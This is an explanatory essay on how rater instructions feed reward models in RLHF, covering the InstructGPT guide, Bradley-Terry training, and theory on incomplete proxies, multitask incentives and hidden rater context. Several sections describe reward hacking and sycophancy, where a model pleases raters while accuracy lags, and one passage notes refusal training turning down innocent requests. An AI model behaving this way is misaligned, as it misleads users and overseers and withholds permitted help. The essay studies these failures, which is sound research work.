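# Rater Instructions and the Choice of What Reward Models Reward

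## How rater instructions turn into a reward signal

Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next word. The result can continue almost any text but isn't much use as an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may carry on as if the question were the opening line of a web page. Developers then train the model further, and one long-established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They pay raters (also called labelers, annotators or crowdworkers) to compare the model's answers, and they use the comparisons to train the model towards the kind of answer raters chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that its author still updates, treats RLHF as one tool among several, since developers now also train on mathematics and code with automatic checks of correctness. RLHF is used where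 no such check exists, on matters like tone and usefulness.

Raters judge answers by instructions, not just by what they like. These instructions include everything that sets out how to judge, such as a written guide, the question on the screen, the rating scales, and the rules for near-ties. They cover some attributes of an answer, such as accuracy or length, and omit others. Theorists who study misaligned objectives have a formal model of a designer who rewards a system for only a few of the things people care about. Do rater instructions work the same way, and if so, which attributes do they leave out?

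### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user asks why the leaves on their tomato plants are going yellow. The developer's model writes two answers. Answer A is three sentences long, names overwatering and a lack of nitrogen as the most likely causes, and ends by asking how often the user waters. Answer B opens with a friendly remark about gardening, lists eight possible causes under headings, and gets one of them wrong. A rater sees both answers under the question "Which answer is better?" The rater has read a guide that describes a good answer as accurate, clear and no longer than it needs to be, so they choose A.

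The file records the prompt, both answers, and a mark beside A. A collection of such records is preference data. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the datasets open to outside analysis typically hold those items, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a rater identifier. The record doesn't include the rater's reason. One rater might choose A because of the error in B, another because A is shorter, and another because the headings looked like padding, and all of them would leave the same record. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the general point that a preference label records a comparative judgement somebody made in a particular situation and does not measure quality directly.

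The developer next trains a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. A well-documented example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes making the reward model by replacing the final layer of a language model, which produces words, with one that produces a number.

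To get from clicks to scores, developers borrow an old statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a hidden strength and takes the chance that a judge picks one item over another to be its share of the two strengths combined. If each strength is written as *e* raised to a score *r*, that chance depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

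Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the file become as probable as possible. For each record, that means making this quantity, the loss, small:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model currently scores A at 2 and B at 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is σ(1), or about 73%. The rater did pick A, so the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater had picked B, the loss would have been 1.31 and the correction much stronger.

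| Score gap in favour of the chosen answer | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss | Strength of the correction to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same results as 2 and 1, because only the gap enters the formula. The gap reflects how often raters choose one kind of answer over another. If they pick answers like A over answers like B 73 times in 100, the total loss over those hundred records is smallest at a gap of 1, whether the raters thought A far better or only just better. A trivial rule that every rater applies the same way therefore produces a wide gap, while an important question on which raters split evenly produces none.

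Real projects get more comparisons from each rater's time. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so one ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, or fewer if the rater marked ties. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. In most cases, only one rater judged each comparison.

The final step needs no raters. The policy, the language model that will become the product, writes an answer to each of a set of fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted from the score a penalty for drifting from the starting model, equal to 0.02 times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the answer had become. An answer that has become a hundred times likelier loses about 0.09 points, so a modest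 gain in score can outweigh the penalty for a large change in the policy's behavior.

The reward model's score is a measurable proxy for what the developer wants. Only the raters read the instructions. The reward model is trained on prompts, answers and the raters' choices, and the policy is trained on the reward model's scores. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the records of those choices, which don't contain the instructions either. The instructions can therefore influence the finished model only through the raters' choices.

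### Where the instructions select

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts a designer's choices into four groups: who rates, what instructions they get, how the designer checks their work, and how the designer combines differing judgements. The designer can select which attributes to reward through any of the first three, though the written instructions are the most visible.

The simplest case is which attributes the instructions name. The imaginary guide above names accuracy, clarity and length. It doesn't mention friendliness, which is therefore an unnamed attribute, or whether an answer asks the user for missing information. Unnamed attributes can still affect the reward. The rater gives one verdict on the whole answer, so a rater who likes B's friendly opening remark may choose B, and the record won't distinguish that choice from one based on accuracy. How much an unnamed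 attribute counts is left to the rater's discretion, the freedom a rater has to decide when the instructions conflict or do not cover the case.

Definitions leave raters less room for interpretation. "Helpful" might mean doing what the user literally asked, working out what the user needed, or stopping short of a full answer so that the user learns something. Coyne contrasts OpenAI's practice with that of Anthropic, whose researchers in 2022 mostly left crowdworkers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne also thinks that most published instructions say too little about whether raters should judge harmlessness by the company's policy, their own views or the standards of the wider community, so the resulting data mix all three. Coyne suggests that this might partly explain why raters so often disagree.

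The InstructGPT figures don't fit that explanation well. All 19 raters who answered a satisfaction survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but the raters who labelled the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues consider that quite high for such a complex task, and note that the researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with one another at about the same rate. Some disagreement would probably remain however carefully the instructions were written. Still, raters can find the same instructions clear and apply different standards.

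The order in which the guide ranks its criteria can also decide which answer wins. If accuracy comes first, answer B loses because of its one mistake, but the same rater comparing the same two answers may choose B if completeness comes first. The record holds only the winner, so changing the order can reverse what the reward model learns from that pair.

The question on the screen can pull raters in a different direction from the guide, even if the guide's list of attributes stays the same. Coyne draws on survey research showing that small changes of wording shift people's answers, and gives examples of how a prompt can change the rater's task. "Which best fits company policy?" invites raters to guess the designers' view. Asking whether most people would find an answer offensive has them report public opinion, and asking whether the system should be able to produce the answer at all puts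 them closer to the position of legislators.

OpenAI's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 and marked yes/no flags for problems such as violent content or failure to follow the task, then ranked the answers against each other. The loss uses only the rankings. If the flags affected the reward model, they did so by drawing raters' attention to certain faults just before the ranking, which is plausible but hard to see from the data. Strength of preference is mostly lost too. Lambert explains that raters may choose from five or eight positions, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce this to a choice between A and B before training. Meta's Llama 2 team kept the size of the difference by building a margin into the loss, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after its benefits shrank.

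Tie rules determine which differences between answers affect the reward model. OpenAI encouraged raters to mark answers of similar quality as tied, then left the tied pairs out of reward-model training. A scale with an even number of positions has no middle, so the rater must favor one answer. Suppose two tomato answers are equally accurate, clear and short, but one is warmer. If raters are encouraged to mark ties, the pair is dropped and the reward model learns nothing about warmth from it. If they must choose, warmth may well decide the rating, even though the guide never mentions it. Rules for skipping tasks have a similar effect. OpenAI generally had raters skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise, which is sensible but leaves less data on the questions where accuracy is hardest to judge.

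The last step is choosing the raters. Ouyang and colleagues labelled a set of examples themselves, gave the same examples to applicants, and used agreement with their own labels as one hiring criterion, with a soft cutoff at 75%. They also rated applicants' sample answers to sensitive prompts. They hired about 40 contractors and settled hard cases for them in a shared chat room. Much of what the researchers wanted could therefore reach the data without appearing in the guide, because they had hired people who already tended to agree with them and corrected them during the work. The paper states that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne calls this the extension model, in which raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. On that model, filtering raters for agreement is good practice, but it means that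 the written guide understates how much selection has taken place.

### Why the selection is hard to see

Companies keep most rater guides private. Lambert describes how an AI developer and a data vendor write long documents covering corner cases and priorities after signing a contract, and notes that the default terms often forbid the open release of what the developer buys. The InstructGPT guide is the usual example, largely because OpenAI released it.

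*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gives some idea of how little companies disclose about their rater instructions. It scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items, one of which was the instructions behind each company's five largest sources of human-generated data. That item belongs to a group of twelve on how companies acquire data, for which the average score was 31%. Google scored 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. The group also covers web crawling and licensed data, so these percentages do not isolate the instructions. However, OpenAI's 8% is one item out of twelve, so it can have met the standard on instructions only if it met it on nothing else in the group, whereas IBM met the standard on all twelve items.

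Guides also change during a project. Ouyang and colleagues amended theirs when raters found it confusing and as their own idea of what to measure developed. The excerpt in their paper comes from the final evaluation guide, which ranked the attributes in a different order from the guide used to label the training data. Lambert writes that commercial vendors deliver preference data in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, with the early weeks spent on calibration. One dataset can easily hold choices made under several versions of the guide, and the items that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list as typical do not include a version number.

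Published datasets do little to fill the gap. The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) found that preference datasets often give no explicit reason why people favoured an answer, and that many lack strict and uniform standards of evaluation. A researcher can count how often the longer answer won, but cannot tell from the dataset whether raters were following a guide that favoured detail or going against one that warned against rambling.

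Reports on finished models are no better, according to Coyne. They often give only partial reasons for design choices, or none. Lambert describes the consequence as a broken feedback loop. The obvious way to test a set of instructions is to compare them with how the trained model behaves, but nobody outside the companies can do this. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to act, but has not made public how it turns that document into what raters read.

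## Theory: what happens when a reward lists only some of what matters

Theory can answer part of the question even though most rater guides are private. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a small mathematical model to work out what happens to everything else a designer cares about when a system is rewarded for only a few of those things and pushes its reward as high as it will go. Anyone who thinks of rater instructions as a hand-picked list is, in effect, claiming that this model describes those instructions.

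### The model

The model represents the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a quantity C, which also rises with every attribute, may not go above zero. Once C reaches zero, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

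The person can't change the world directly and has to work through a robot, which stands for any AI system. Listing all L attributes would take too much effort, so the person picks J of them, fewer than L, and writes a proxy utility that rises with those J and does not depend on the rest. The robot then moves the world from one feasible state to another to raise the proxy. The model assumes that the robot eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go, but assumes nothing about which states the world passes through on the way.

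Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. If one of them, say politeness, were still slightly above its floor, lowering it would loosen the constraint, and the robot could use the freed resource to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would go up, so the process would not have settled. The same argument applies to any unmentioned attribute above its floor.

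Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't find this surprising, and they note that it may not be a bad outcome. The harm depends on how low each attribute can go. If the lowest possible politeness is a plain, businesslike tone, few people would mind.

### A worked example

Their example is a system that ranks posts on a social network. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is harder but possible, so the designer includes those two in the proxy and leaves out diversity and well-being.

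Take a start of (2, 2, 6, 6), with the attributes in that order. The squares add up to 80, so the system has some slack. One route to the top of the proxy looks like this:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7, 3.7, 6, 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.7, 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

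The proxy rises at every row. Utility also rises at first, because the robot uses up the slack and then trades plentiful diversity and well-being for scarce revenue and engagement. After (5, 5, 5, 5), utility falls with each step, because the lost diversity and well-being are worth more than the added revenue and engagement. The final step lowers utility the most, by nearly 1.9, while adding only about 0.14 to the proxy.

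In the model, an attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. Because the constraint squares each attribute's level, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start, sensitivity is 1/4 for the two attributes in the proxy and 1/12 for the two outside it, so the proxy happens to reward the attributes the designer should most want to increase. At the turning point, (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 1/10. By (7, 7, 1, 1), the unmentioned attributes are seven times as sensitive as the ones the robot is still increasing.

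The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being can't go below 0. Theorem 2 covers what happens when they can. It shows that, under a certain condition, for any level of utility and any incomplete proxy, the floors on the attributes can be set low enough that optimizing the proxy must end at or below that level. The condition is that, for every value *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states with utility of at least *u* scores highest on the proxy. If the floors are low enough, the robot can still do better on the proxy by lowering an unmentioned attribute further, so the proxy's maximum lies outside the set and the robot eventually leaves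 it.

The result depends on this condition. If the limit applied to the plain sum of the attributes instead of to their squares, the robot could swap diversity for revenue one for one indefinitely without changing utility, which is also a plain sum. Neglecting an attribute does unlimited damage only when trade-offs get worse the further they go.

The theorem's unlimited loss requires a constraint that keeps loosening as an attribute falls. The squares don't provide this, because a negative number squared uses up the budget just as a positive one does. If each unit that an attribute falls below zero instead frees one unit of the budget of 100, the loss can keep growing. With a floor of −10 for both unmentioned attributes, revenue and engagement reach about 7.7 each and utility is −4.5. With a floor of −50, they reach 10 each and utility is −80. The possible loss from a written answer therefore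 depends on how bad its unmentioned attributes can get, which is limited for formatting but can include a death if the answer gets a drug dose wrong.

### What helps in the model

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing the unmentioned attributes. With diversity and well-being held at 6, the robot can use only the slack, and it stops at (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6) with a utility of 19.5, which is better than the start but short of the best possible 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the remedy is hard to carry out, since the system must leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

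The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. At fixed intervals, the designer checks the state of the world and either supplies a new proxy or switches the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot can waste resources freely, because it could greatly reduce diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the next check, so it is safest never to switch the robot on. The model therefore includes an efficiency assumption, under which the robot lowers an unmentioned attribute only when that is needed to raise the proxy. Theorem 3 shows that if the proxy consists of the J attributes with the highest current sensitivities, any gain in the proxy also raises utility, as long as the world stays close to its current state.

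In the example, a designer who begins with revenue and engagement should watch until all four attributes are at 5 and then stop the robot. A designer who looks too late, when revenue and engagement are at 6 and diversity and well-being have fallen to 3.7, can switch the proxy to those last two attributes and run the robot again. Combining frequent proxy updates with a freeze on unmentioned attributes works better still. If the proxy at each step consists of the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best possible state. All of this assumes that the designer notices which attributes are getting worse. Similarly, a developer who finds a fault in a trained model can revise the rater instructions and collect new ratings.

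A third protection is weaker optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies systems that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes, including objectives fitted to human choices as in RLHF. Under the paper's conditions, a capable enough system ends in catastrophe, and preventing this through the objective alone would require an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces valuable results, which is the same pattern as the hump in the table above, on a larger scale. The result concerns systems able to steer the world into extreme states. A model that writes one answer at a time has less room to do this than an agent running a company's software.

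### Teachers, builders and incomplete contracts

Economists studied this problem in people long before it came up in machines. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) began from a dispute at the time over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of whatever the tests covered. Earlier models couldn't represent the opponents' worry because they gave a worker a single task and let only the amount of effort vary.

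Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest result is about a home remodeling job. The builder divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and courtesy, which the homeowner can't. For a fixed price, the builder is willing to work, say, 40 hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for 25 hours of care and 15 of speed and get them. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for finishing early, an hour spent on speed earns something and an hour spent on care earns nothing, so all the hours go to speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care is worthless. Under that assumption, the best contract has no bonus, even though the homeowner could measure punctuality perfectly.

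The result depends on a teacher having to divide the same hours between the two kinds of attention. If practice in basic skills also makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding test scores does less harm and can be a good idea.

Holmström (2016) argues in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that an employer can encourage a hard-to-measure task either by paying for some poor measure of it or by paying less for the easily measured task that competes with it. His cautionary example is Wells Fargo, whose branch managers had strong daily incentives to sell more products per customer. Some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and its reputation suffered.

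Weak incentives work on the builder because the builder is willing to do some careful work anyway. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does only what its proxy rewards, so weakening the proxy would only slow it down. A language model is somewhere in between. Before any raters are involved, it has already learned a great deal from human writing, including a fair amount of accuracy and manners, and OpenAI's penalty for drifting from the starting model preserves some of that. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) formalizes this intuition. When the proxy correlates with the true reward across the starting policy's behavior, the gain in true reward is at least the proxy reward minus a term for how far the policy has moved. A policy that stays close enough to its starting point therefore need not drive the unlisted attributes anywhere near their minimums. The bound is conservative and sometimes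 can't certify a better policy that exists.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' model to AI and allow the reward to drive behavior only partly. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the reward signal drives the system's behavior, rather than goals it has already absorbed. If an attribute has true weight *w* and weight *r* in the reward, the system acts as if its weight were λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*. An attribute outside the reward has *r* = 0, so its weight falls to (1 − λ)*w*. They prove that the system puts too little effort into such attributes for any λ above zero.

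Some loss is inevitable in their model, but its size varies enormously. Putting their weights into the social network example, with every true weight equal to 1, gives these end points:

| Pull of the reward signal (λ) | Final state | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.9, 6.9, 1.4, 1.4 | 16.6 |
| 0.9 | 7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |

At λ = 0.5, the designer loses 5% of the best possible value. The designer ends up below the starting utility of 16 only if the system follows the reward almost exclusively.

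The theory also draws on the study of contracts, which lawyers and economists have long accepted can't cover every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, and call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers can't foresee every case, and writing down the ones they do foresee takes time. Whoever enforces a contract can't verify some things. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting a judge with better information to fill it later.

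### Matching the model to rater instructions

Most of the model's parts have an obvious counterpart in training on raters' judgements.

| In the model | In training |
|---|---|
| The L attributes | Everything that makes an answer better or worse for the people it affects |
| Utility | How good the answer really is |
| The resource constraint | Limited length, limited reader attention, and qualities the policy can't improve all at once |
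| The J attributes in the proxy | The named attributes in the rater instructions |
| The proxy utility | The reward model's score |
| The robot | The learning algorithm and the policy it adjusts |
| The starting state | The policy before reinforcement learning |
| Replacing the proxy | New instructions, new ratings, a new reward model |

The theory applies poorly to reward models in how it links the named attributes to the score. In the theoretical model, the designer writes the proxy, so an attribute missing from the list can't affect it. A developer instead fits the reward model to raters' choices, and raters see whole answers, so attributes missing from their instructions can still affect the score.

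Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward covers only boxes. A human mover paid on the same terms would walk around the vase. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the mover reads it as containing an implied term against breaking things and expects trouble for ignoring that term. Raters also apply rules that aren't written down. The imaginary guide for the tomato question doesn't prohibit insulting the user, but any rater would still mark down an insulting answer.

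So implied terms can enter the reward through raters' choices, and even a small weight on them has a large effect. If raters give the two unmentioned attributes a fifth of the weight they deserve, the arithmetic is the same as for λ = 0.8 above, and the system ends at 16.6 instead of 14.1. The effect is larger in the version where attributes have no lower limit. There, a weight of one tenth stops the fall below zero, because lowering both attributes by one unit would now lose 0.2 in score and gain only 0.14.

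However, raters can apply implied terms only to differences between the answers they compare. If the early policy never insults anyone, no comparison penalizes insults, and the score of an insulting answer depends on how the reward model extrapolates. A human mover applies the norm against breaking vases in every new room, but the policy is trained on a score that includes such norms only where some pair of answers called for them.

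Wang and Huang argue that having one evaluator judge the whole of a system's work would leave nearly everything else uncontrolled, because a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator is. This overstates the problem of omission. Utility in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is also a single number, and it depends on all L attributes. An attribute is safe if the score falls when that attribute falls, and a single score can do that for many attributes together. However, the developer can't tell from a single score which attribute changed it.

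### Four cases

Whether the theory applies to a given attribute therefore depends on whether the instructions name it and whether raters' choices follow it. Either can be true without the other, so there are four cases, each with its own prediction about what optimization does.

An attribute that is named and judged should improve with training and stay improved, but it can also be given too much weight. If the score gives one attribute in the social network example twice its proper weight, and the others their proper weight, that attribute ends at 7.6 and the other three at 3.8, with utility at 18.9 instead of 20. A subtler problem arises because raters often choose an answer for what they expect it to lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that standard reward learning can then reward the means for its own sake. In the paper's smallest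 example, a system starts in a state worth 0, must pass through a stage worth −1 to reach a large prize, and then returns to the starting state for a long time. If the learned reward gives the middle stage even a twentieth of the prize, the best policy under that reward is to stay in the middle stage forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. A guide that asks for step-by-step explanations because they help readers could go wrong in the same way, with training adding steps beyond the point where they help anyone.

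Accuracy on a specialist question is the standard example of an attribute that the instructions name but raters can't check. Raters reward the appearance of accuracy instead, such as confidence, detail, and perhaps agreement with what they already believe. Holmström's lecture has a two-line model of this, in which measured output is real work plus manipulation and the employer values only the real work. Stronger incentives on the measure increase both. Wang and Huang apply the same logic to sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. If raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward gives too much weight to pleasing users and the system does it too much. The prediction is that raters' approval rises during training while accuracy, checked by someone better equipped, lags behind or falls. Emphasizing accuracy more in the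 guide wouldn't help much, since raters already know to look for it.

Raters use their discretion to judge some attributes that the guide doesn't name, so these attributes shouldn't fall to their minimum. Their weight in the score depends on the tastes of the people the developer hired, so it should shift when the rater pool changes, even if the guide stays the same. Those tastes aren't necessarily good. Raters may care about courtesy, but they may also like flattery or long answers.

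Theorem 1 applies most directly to the fourth case, where an attribute is unnamed and ignored. If the attribute competes with rewarded ones for length or effort, it should decline, and decline further the longer the developer trains. Wang and Huang point out that an attribute outside the reward can also improve when the work that improves a rewarded attribute improves it too. For example, making an argument more accurate may also make it more coherent. An attribute with no link to the rewarded ones should stay roughly as it was in the starting model. Because the score doesn't depend on the unrewarded attribute, the developer has to detect any decline some other way.

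### When raters judge by different criteria

The cases so far treat raters as if they agreed, but raters often judge by different standards, which the file doesn't record. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It includes who the rater is and what objective the rater was working to. They also apply the term to raters who interpret the labeling instructions differently.

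Their main theorem shows that, with enough data, a reward model trained on such a mixture ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating each alternative.

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take. One candidate answer gives the full figures, another gives a general warning and suggests a pharmacist, and a third refuses. Under the rater guide, answers should be both useful and cautious, but neither quality is given priority. Of the raters, 60% take this to mean that usefulness comes first, and they rank the full answer highest, then the general warning, then the refusal. The other 40% put caution first and rank the answers in the reverse order.

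| Answer | Chance of beating each of the others | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.6 + 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| Partial | 0.4 + 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.4 + 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.27 |

The scores in the last column come from the loss function used to train reward models. When this loss is at its minimum, each answer's total predicted wins equal its total wins in the data. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by total wins. A policy trained on these scores learns to give the full answer every time, even though 40% of the raters ranked it last. The scores don't show this disagreement, because the records could have looked the same if all the raters had held the same view and each had chosen a little erratically, picking the full answer 60% of the time.

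Borda count also doesn't directly account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to leave the grants out. If reading about the grants makes each of 80 users worse off by one unit and each of 20 users better off by ten, telling everyone has a net benefit of 120 units, but users would vote against it four to one.

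The rule can also reward dishonest rating. Suppose the cautious 40% in the painkiller example know how the others will vote, and claim to like the partial answer best, then the refusal, then the full answer. The partial answer now beats the refusal every time, and its total rises to 1.4, ahead of the full answer's 1.2. The cautious raters get their second choice instead of their last. Raters paid by the task probably don't coordinate like this, but if they did, nobody could tell from the data.

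When hidden context shifts raters' valuations in the same random way for every answer, the fitted scores still rank answers by their average value to raters. When it affects some answers more than others, the scores may not rank answers this way, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of learning from comparisons alone can always recover the average.

A guide that ranked usefulness against caution would remove the split over the painkiller, but the outcome would then depend on the guide's writer having ranked them correctly. Leaving the order open lets raters supply judgement the writer lacked, but their judgements are then averaged by a rule that nobody chose. A partial solution is for the reward model to estimate a distribution of possible scores for each answer. A wide distribution marks answers on which raters' criteria may conflict, so a developer can examine them. Siththaranjan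 and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's published preference data, which combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. Their method found signs of two objectives without being told which comparisons served which.

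## Published instructions: which attributes raters were told to judge

An attribute falls into one of those four cases partly depending on whether the instructions name it. Anyone can check the instructions for InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues printed about a page of the guide in an appendix.

### Helpful, truthful and harmless

OpenAI's raters had to judge whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. Each word came with a definition and a few examples.

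A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps them with their task. In the examples, it uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask even if they put it badly, and doesn't assume "football" means American football. If the instruction is too confusing, it asks the user to clarify. It doesn't ramble, repeat the question or invent unnecessary context. The examples warn against overlong answers but not incomplete ones.

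A truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A summary should use only information from the source text. If a question has a false premise, the answer should correct it. When a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for instance, the model should say that she didn't, rather than that the reason is unclear.

"Harmless" has the widest definition. It covers physical, psychological and social harm to people, damage to property and the environment, and harm to the institutions and resources that people's well-being depends on. The examples are much narrower: disrespect and bias, abusive or threatening language, unrequested sexual or violent content, bad real-world advice, and promoting illegal activity. A rater can spot most of these in the text, but would have to imagine how a response might damage an institution.

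Because these qualities can conflict, OpenAI gave raters rules for choosing between answers. For most tasks, raters should rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They should prefer the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task doesn't involve a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications. In the tomato example, a rater who found answer B's eight causes much more useful, and its one error minor, would have to choose B. If the user had asked about the dose of a medicine, the same difference in usefulness and accuracy would favor A. When two answers are about equally helpful but are wrong or harmful in different ways, raters should rank the one more likely to harm the end user lower. If they can't tell which is more likely to cause harm, they mark a tie.

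For borderline cases, raters asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. Most people expect a customer assistant to be polite, patient and neutral about politics, so raters could reward these attributes even though the guide doesn't name them. These expectations work like the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe in contracts. The test also puts raters in the user's position, which makes it hard to notice harm to anyone else.

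The screen added up to eleven yes/no questions about each answer. One repeated the customer-assistant test. Others covered invented facts, sexual or violent content, harmful advice and the denigration of protected groups. Two asked whether the answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, which the published definitions don't mention. Ouyang and colleagues found that most of these features were too rare in their data to show significant differences between models.

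Earlier in the project, the screen also had a question about whether the answer was potentially harmful. OpenAI dropped it because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the text. A toxic paragraph from a public chatbot is harmful, but the same paragraph may help somebody building a toxicity filter. OpenAI replaced the question with ones about features of the text itself, which Ouyang and colleagues call proxy criteria. The written definition still covered harm in the world, but the on-screen questions covered only its more visible signs.

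### One order for training, another for testing

OpenAI wrote the excerpt for the final evaluation, in which raters compared finished models. While raters were labelling the training data, OpenAI had them treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model learned from those labels, so quoting the excerpt as InstructGPT's training objective reverses the priorities.

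Ouyang and colleagues write that the evaluation order reflects their actual priorities. They trained on the other order because putting harmlessness first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they hadn't settled how to do that. They thought that what the model refuses should probably be adjustable, since risks differ between applications, and that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. These are reasonable concerns, but they meant that OpenAI knowingly optimized a proxy that differed from its goal. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the proxy included every attribute but gave some the wrong weight.

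The order matters only when the qualities conflict, which may not have happened often. Raters marked about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as involving sensitive content, although not every prompt was checked. Helpfulness and truthfulness can conflict over any factual question, but a false answer usually isn't much help. A lower-ranked attribute can still earn reward. Although raters had ranked truthfulness below helpfulness, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should draw only on text the user supplied, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but it was no less biased. The order probably mattered most when the user wanted something harmful, where it favored doing what the user asked.

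The same gap between training and testing appears in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. Raters who compared summaries for training had a list of six attributes, with more weight on those near the top:

1. essence (is it a good representation of the post?)
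2. clarity
3. accuracy
4. purpose (does it serve the same purpose as the post?)
5. concision
6. style

For a separate evaluation, raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, but not on concision. The training instructions also included accuracy, but defined it as containing the same information as the post, so a summary could fail by leaving something out. In the evaluation, accuracy meant adding nothing false, and a summary with any detail not found in the post, however small, could score at most 5.

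The trained models did better than the baselines on all four axes, with the largest gain on coverage. They also wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the largest model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only on examples. The raters' guide listed representing the post first and concision fifth, which could have encouraged the extra length, though raters might prefer longer summaries under any guide.

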